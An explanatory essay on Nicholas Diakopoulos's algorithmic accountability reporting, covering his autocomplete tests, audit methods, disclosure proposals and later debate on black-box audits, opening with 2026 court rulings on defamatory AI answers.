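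Courts have only recently begun to rule on AI answers. In July 2026, in *Starbuck v. Google LLC* (2026), a Delaware Superior Court judge refused to dismiss a lawsuit by the conservative activist Robby Starbuck, who alleges that Google's chatbot Bard invented sexual assault accusations against him. According to Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026), the judge relied on ordinary defamation precedents at this early stage and left the new questions about AI for later.

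A Munich regional court, LG München I, went further on 28 May 2026, granting a temporary injunction against Google over its AI Overviews, the machine-written summaries above search results. The overviews had falsely accused two publishers of scams and subscription traps. The case began with autocomplete. According to the law firm SKW Schwarz, Google suggested "Betrugsmasche" (scam) when users typed a publishing company's name, and selecting the suggestion brought up an AI Overview.

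The court held Google directly liable for the overviews as its own content. The BGH had also called suggestions Google's own content, but had let the company wait for a complaint before acting. PPC Land's *Google loses host privilege for AI Overviews on three grounds in Munich* explains why the Munich court would not let Google wait. The websites behind the overviews had never made the accusations, so the publishers could not sue those sites instead.

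This distinction is unconvincing, because R.S. had also said that no search result linked him to fraud, and there was no website for him to sue either. The court had two better grounds, which DAC Beachcroft, another law firm, reports: Google could review what its overviews said, and people can use the internet perfectly well without them.

German courts may still disagree. Grünecker's *AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (2026) calls the issue an emerging debate and discusses a Berlin decision that came within days of the Munich ruling. Google has said it will appeal the Munich ruling, according to London Freelance Branch's *Google is liable as publisher of 'AI' output*. If the ruling stands, Google could wait for a complaint before removing "scam" from a company's suggestions, but would be liable for a false AI overview as soon as a user clicked that suggestion.

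## October 2013 to 2015: the Atlantic essay and the Tow Center report

In early October 2013, Diakopoulos published an essay in The Atlantic that used his autocomplete tests to argue for a new kind of journalism. The essay opens with Yelp, a website where customers review local businesses. The data scientist Cathy O'Neil's blog, mathbabe, reposted the essay on 8 October.

Some business owners pay for fake reviews that praise their own business or criticize a competitor. Yelp used an algorithm to find suspicious reviews and move them to a separate page, where fewer people would see them. The algorithm missed some fakes and demoted some honest reviews. Owners complained that it had hidden all their best reviews and left them with an average of one or two stars. In *Algorithms, Journalism & Democracy*, the slides from a talk, McBride and Diakopoulos (2014) wrote that Yelp filtered 16% of reviews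 and that one more star was worth 5 to 9% of revenue.

An owner in this position would want Yelp to explain its filter. Diakopoulos thought such transparency was useful but limited. If Yelp published the signs of a fake review, people who write fakes would learn to avoid them, and competitors could copy the method. An algorithm is also harder to explain than a spreadsheet, and few people would try to understand the explanation.

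Governments have less reason to keep trade secrets, but Diakopoulos wrote in the essay that the US Freedom of Information Act could not force an agency to reveal how it had used an algorithm. He was slightly more hopeful in the Tow Center report, writing that the act applied to source code in theory, although agencies could withhold software supplied by outside companies as a trade secret. He also doubted official self-reporting. The office that oversees US intelligence agencies had told Congress that it did no data mining in 2012, but Edward Snowden's leaks about the National Security Agency suggested otherwise.

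Reverse engineering doesn't require anyone's permission, so Diakopoulos proposed it as a complement to transparency. He used a study by Latanya Sweeney of Harvard to illustrate its main weakness, which is that it can reveal a pattern without revealing the cause. Sweeney found that ads for Instant Checkmate, a background-check service, used the word "arrest" more often when she searched for names associated with Black people than for names associated with white people. Her results could not show whether this came from Google's system, Instant Checkmate's choices, or prejudice in society. For example, if users clicked more often on "arrest" ads beside some names, a program that favored popular ads could have learned the pattern from them. Similarly, Bing's block on "homosexual" doesn't show that anyone at Microsoft wanted to hide the word.

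### From a draft to a journal article

On 5 December 2013, Diakopoulos presented a draft of the report at Columbia's journalism school. The panelists were O'Neil, the computer scientist Clifford Stein, and Scott Klein of the investigative newsroom ProPublica. O'Neil wrote that day that the draft had much in common with the essay. Diakopoulos signed the finished text later that month.

The Tow Center most likely published Diakopoulos's report in February 2014. He gave that date in his slides that October, as did another Tow Center report, *The Art and Science of Data-Driven Journalism*. The Tow Center's web page for Diakopoulos's report has the date 1 January 2014, which looks like a placeholder. The Columbia Journalism Review's copy, the Tow Center's *Algorithmic Accountability* (2014), is dated 3 December 2014. This must be when it was reposted, because the other Tow Center report had already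 cited Diakopoulos's report that spring.

Diakopoulos then wrote a version, also called *Algorithmic Accountability* (2015), for the academic journal *Digital Journalism*. It used the same framework and five case studies, and was part of a special issue that Seth Lewis (2014) introduced in *Journalism in an era of big data*.

### Four kinds of decision

Diakopoulos starts the report with four kinds of decisions that algorithms make. They rank things (prioritization), sort them into categories (classification), link them to one another (association), and include or exclude them (filtering). Autocomplete does all four. Bing ranks the possible endings of a query, classifies some as obscene and filters them out. When it suggests "torchmark corporation job scam", it associates an insurer with a crime.

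Diakopoulos's example of useful prioritization is New York City's ranking of buildings for fire inspections. The share of inspections that led to orders to leave an unsafe building rose from 13% to 70%. Inspectors therefore wasted fewer visits, but the figure doesn't show how many dangerous buildings ranked too low to be inspected.

The city also ranked teachers, using a model that tried to separate a teacher's contribution from pupils' earlier performance. News organizations obtained the scores, which showed a correlation of only 24% between the same teacher's different classes. If this is an ordinary correlation coefficient of 0.24, a teacher's score with one class accounts for about 6% of the variation in scores with another (0.24² ≈ 0.06). Outsiders could not work out why the scores were so erratic without knowing the criteria behind them.

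Diakopoulos's example of classification is Content ID, which scans YouTube uploads for copyrighted music. The program can remove a video even if the law permits its use of the music, so YouTube, like a search engine, has to balance false positives against false negatives.

An association can be accurate and still lead to an unfair decision. In a brochure for its fraud-detection software, IBM described a man who had applied to become a foster parent. The software linked him to his brother, a convicted felon, through a shared address and phone number, and IBM recommended turning him down. The link was correct, unlike the one a reader might draw between Congressman Connolly and a Canadian robber. A reporter should instead question the rule that a brother's conviction is enough to disqualify someone.

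Diakopoulos's example of filtering is Weibo, a Chinese social network that used a program to scan posts and remove objectionable ones before publication. The program alerted a human censor to uncertain cases. A test from outside would show which posts disappeared but not whether a person or the program had removed them.

### What a reporter can see and change

Diakopoulos distinguishes between algorithms whose inputs and outputs are both visible and those that reveal only their outputs. New York's teacher rankings belong to the second group, since reporters had the scores but not the data behind them. He calls autocomplete an "ideal situation" for a reporter because he could choose every query and record every answer.

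This description is too generous, because the query a user types is only one of the inputs to autocomplete. The search engines also used millions of earlier searches, which Diakopoulos could neither see nor change, so he couldn't be sure whether an empty list meant a blocked word or a rare one.

The same difficulty affects his case about executives' trading plans. American executives can arrange in advance to trade shares on a certain date or at a certain price, which helps protect them from accusations of insider trading. The Wall Street Journal collected millions of trading forms to look for plans with suspiciously profitable timing. Diakopoulos classes this case as fully visible because the reporters knew when each trade took place and at what price. But the plans were secret, and a well-timed sale might have been triggered by something like a competitor's share price. Reporters have to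 decide which inputs to check, and they may leave out the one that explains the trade.

ProPublica made a mistake of this kind. During the 2012 presidential campaign, Dan Sinker, who headed a project for technologists in newsrooms, noticed that Barack Obama's campaign was sending people slightly different versions of the same email. ProPublica asked recipients to forward their emails and fill out a survey about themselves, including whether they had donated, and eventually gathered thousands of emails. In one instance it reported that the campaign was targeting people by age. Klein told Diakopoulos that his team learned after the election that the campaign had used donation history, which was correlated with age.

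If older recipients had donated more often, an email meant for past donors would have gone mostly to older people, and the campaign would have seemed to choose recipients by age. ProPublica could have checked this by comparing donors and non-donors of the same age, if it had enough emails from each group. With autocomplete, Diakopoulos could change one word of a query and keep the rest the same. He considered such experiments more powerful than analyzing data that someone else had produced.

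### Choosing a target, sampling it and finding a story

Diakopoulos divides an investigation into three tasks, starting with the choice of an algorithm. He suggests asking how many people it affects, how serious its mistakes could be, and whether it has broken an expectation about how it should behave. Autocomplete was a good target because Google had publicly stated how it expected autocomplete to behave.

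The next task is sampling, which means deciding which inputs to give the algorithm. Diakopoulos chose his list of sex-related words to suit his question, but a sample must also reflect what users experience. Michael Keller learned this at The Daily Beast when he investigated which words the iPhone would not correct when misspelled, such as "abortion" and "rape". He ran a large dictionary through an Apple API, then noticed that an actual iPhone corrected some words that the API had not. He had to start again with simulated iPhones on several computers, using a script that typed each word and clicked on it to see whether a correction appeared.

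Sampling was also laborious for the Wall Street Journal team that investigated online prices, because there was no convenient API. Jeremy Singer-Vine and his colleagues had to make their computers appear to visit shopping sites from different places and with different browsing histories. They found that Staples, Home Depot and several other companies varied their prices. At Staples, the distance to a competitor's store explained about 90% of the pattern.

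Diakopoulos warns that random variation can mislead reporters in such a test. A shop might be experimenting by showing different versions of a page to different visitors, so if a stapler costs $14 in one town and $16 in another, the difference may have nothing to do with the towns. When an algorithm changes quickly, he recommends sending all the inputs at once. This would help with autocomplete too, since a trending search could enter Bing's suggestions within minutes.

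The last task is to find a story in the results. The price team first looked for sites where prices varied by location in a way that did not seem random, then wrote custom code to examine each site. Rob Barry, who worked on the trading plans, used clustering and simulated data to find unusual plans. Diakopoulos looked for suggestions that broke the law or the search engines' own rules.

Reporters who use any of these methods still have to ask about motive. Klein had considered using a program to detect gerrymandering, the drawing of electoral districts to favor one party. He decided against it because gerrymandering is "a motive, not a shape". A program can flag a strangely shaped district, but a river or an old county line might explain the shape. Reporters would need to find out what the people who drew the district were trying to achieve.

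### Legal and ethical risks

Diakopoulos knew of no US law that directly restricted reverse engineering except the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, which has exemptions. But software licenses often forbid it, so a reporter may have to break a contract to learn how a program works. Diakopoulos was more worried about the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking. Andrew Auernheimer had received a 41-month prison sentence for using a script to collect customer information that AT&T had accidentally left on a public website. An appeals court overturned the conviction in April 2014, but only because prosecutors had tried him in the wrong state. Diakopoulos advised reporters to consult a lawyer first.

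The risks of an audit depend on its method. In their 2014 slides, McBride and Diakopoulos listed five kinds of audit, taken from work by Christian Sandvig and colleagues. Diakopoulos's tests fit the description of a "scraping audit", in which a program collects inputs and outputs. McBride and Diakopoulos warned that this kind can run into trouble with license agreements and the hacking law. The Wall Street Journal's fake shoppers were closer to a "sock puppet" audit, which raises ethical questions about deception. ProPublica's email project was a "crowdsourced audit", in which real users supply the data. The other two kinds are reading the code and surveying users about their experience.

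Publishing the results can also do harm. A detailed account of Google's ranking might help spammers push their pages up the search results. A list of "child" queries that still produced suggestions would help Google repair its filter, but until it did, the list could also help people looking for abuse images. Diakopoulos advised reporters to maximize the expected public benefit and minimize the risk of harm, which leaves them to judge how much to reveal.

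### Five things companies could disclose

Some of the questions that reverse engineering leaves open would be easy for a company to answer. Diakopoulos proposed five kinds of information as a starting point for a disclosure policy:

1. The criteria for ranking, emphasizing or removing things, with definitions. Bing would have to explain what it meant by "offensive".
2. The data and settings that the algorithm uses. Google could say whether its filter looks at web pages as well as the words of a query.
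3. The rates of false positives and false negatives, and the reason for the balance between them.
4. The training data, its possible biases, and how the algorithm changes as it learns.
5. The definitions and thresholds for treating two things as similar or putting something in a category. Microsoft could say how many adult results it takes to block a word.

The error rates would be especially valuable, because nobody outside the company can calculate them without knowing everything the filter removed. They would also be fairly safe to publish. The exact threshold for adult content might help someone get around the filter, but knowing that it wrongly blocks 2% of harmless suggestions doesn't.

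Diakopoulos thought it might be too early to set a standard. He left open how often companies should disclose this information, and whether they should tell the public or only an independent auditor. He expected newspapers to face the same conflict between openness and secrecy when they began to use algorithms themselves.

### Can outside tests explain a system?

In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024), Casper, Kolt and colleagues point out that an outsider can't study a filter separately from the rest of the system. Diakopoulos had this problem in 2013, when he could see Bing's final autocomplete suggestions but not the list before filtering. Casper and colleagues also warn that an audit's results depend on which inputs the auditor chooses, and that a company familiar with a test can fix the tested cases without fixing the underlying flaw. For example, Google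 could have deleted every suggestion that Diakopoulos quoted in Slate without changing its filter.

Casper and colleagues want auditors to have access to the inner workings of a model and to what they call "outside-the-box" information, such as code, documentation, training data and the company's own test results. Diakopoulos had asked for some of this in 2013. In both the essay and the report, he told journalists to combine reverse engineering with interviews and documents, because designers can explain their goals, their constraints and how a system has changed.

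This answers the objection in principle, but a company can refuse to talk. When Diakopoulos asked Microsoft about "homosexual", he got only a short explanation. Reporters investigating a private search engine have no power to demand more, whereas elected officials can, as Next City's *The Next Challenge for Mayors* points out, at least in theory demand an explanation of the formulas their governments use.

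*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that black-box access is the minimum for an informative audit, because a black-box test provides evidence about the actual system and works whatever technology is inside. But the paper goes too far in claiming that the results are "guaranteed to be faithful" to how a system behaves in practice. Keller's results from the Apple API did not match what iPhone users saw.

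In *Seeing without knowing*, Mike Ananny and Kate Crawford argue against the opposite assumption, that looking inside a system is enough to understand and control it. When Google's photo software labeled Black people as gorillas, the company's engineers had complete access to the system but still could not say precisely where the problem arose. Ananny and Crawford would rather look "across" a system, at how its code, data, users and institutions affect one another.

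Their argument is a bigger problem for Diakopoulos's five disclosures than for his tests. They think people learn about complex systems partly by interacting with them, which is what he did with autocomplete. But they also point out that an audit that doesn't follow a system over time misses its earlier versions and the reasons it changed. A single round of queries in 2013 has this weakness, as would a single interview with an engineer.

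### How Diakopoulos later described the method

In a March 2014 radio interview, which WNYC Studios transcribed as *Holding Algorithms Accountable*, Diakopoulos compared his approach to that of a biologist who pokes a cell a thousand times to see how it reacts. He said one could poke an algorithm a million times. He again recommended asking the designers what they had intended.

Diakopoulos had been less sure that this work could become a regular beat for reporters. While he was writing the Tow Center report, Chase Davis of The New York Times told him that a beat "would be a stretch" because the subject had no unifying theme. Some years later, in *The Algorithms Beat*, Diakopoulos wrote that one was slowly forming and cited ProPublica's "Machine Bias" series as an example of the new reporting.

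By then he defined algorithmic accountability reporting as a "re-orientation of the traditional watchdog function of journalism" towards the power that people wield through algorithms. In the 2013 essay he had said that reverse engineering was at the core of such reporting. The later definition would also cover the work of a reporter who never ran a query but persuaded Bing's engineers to explain the block on "homosexual".
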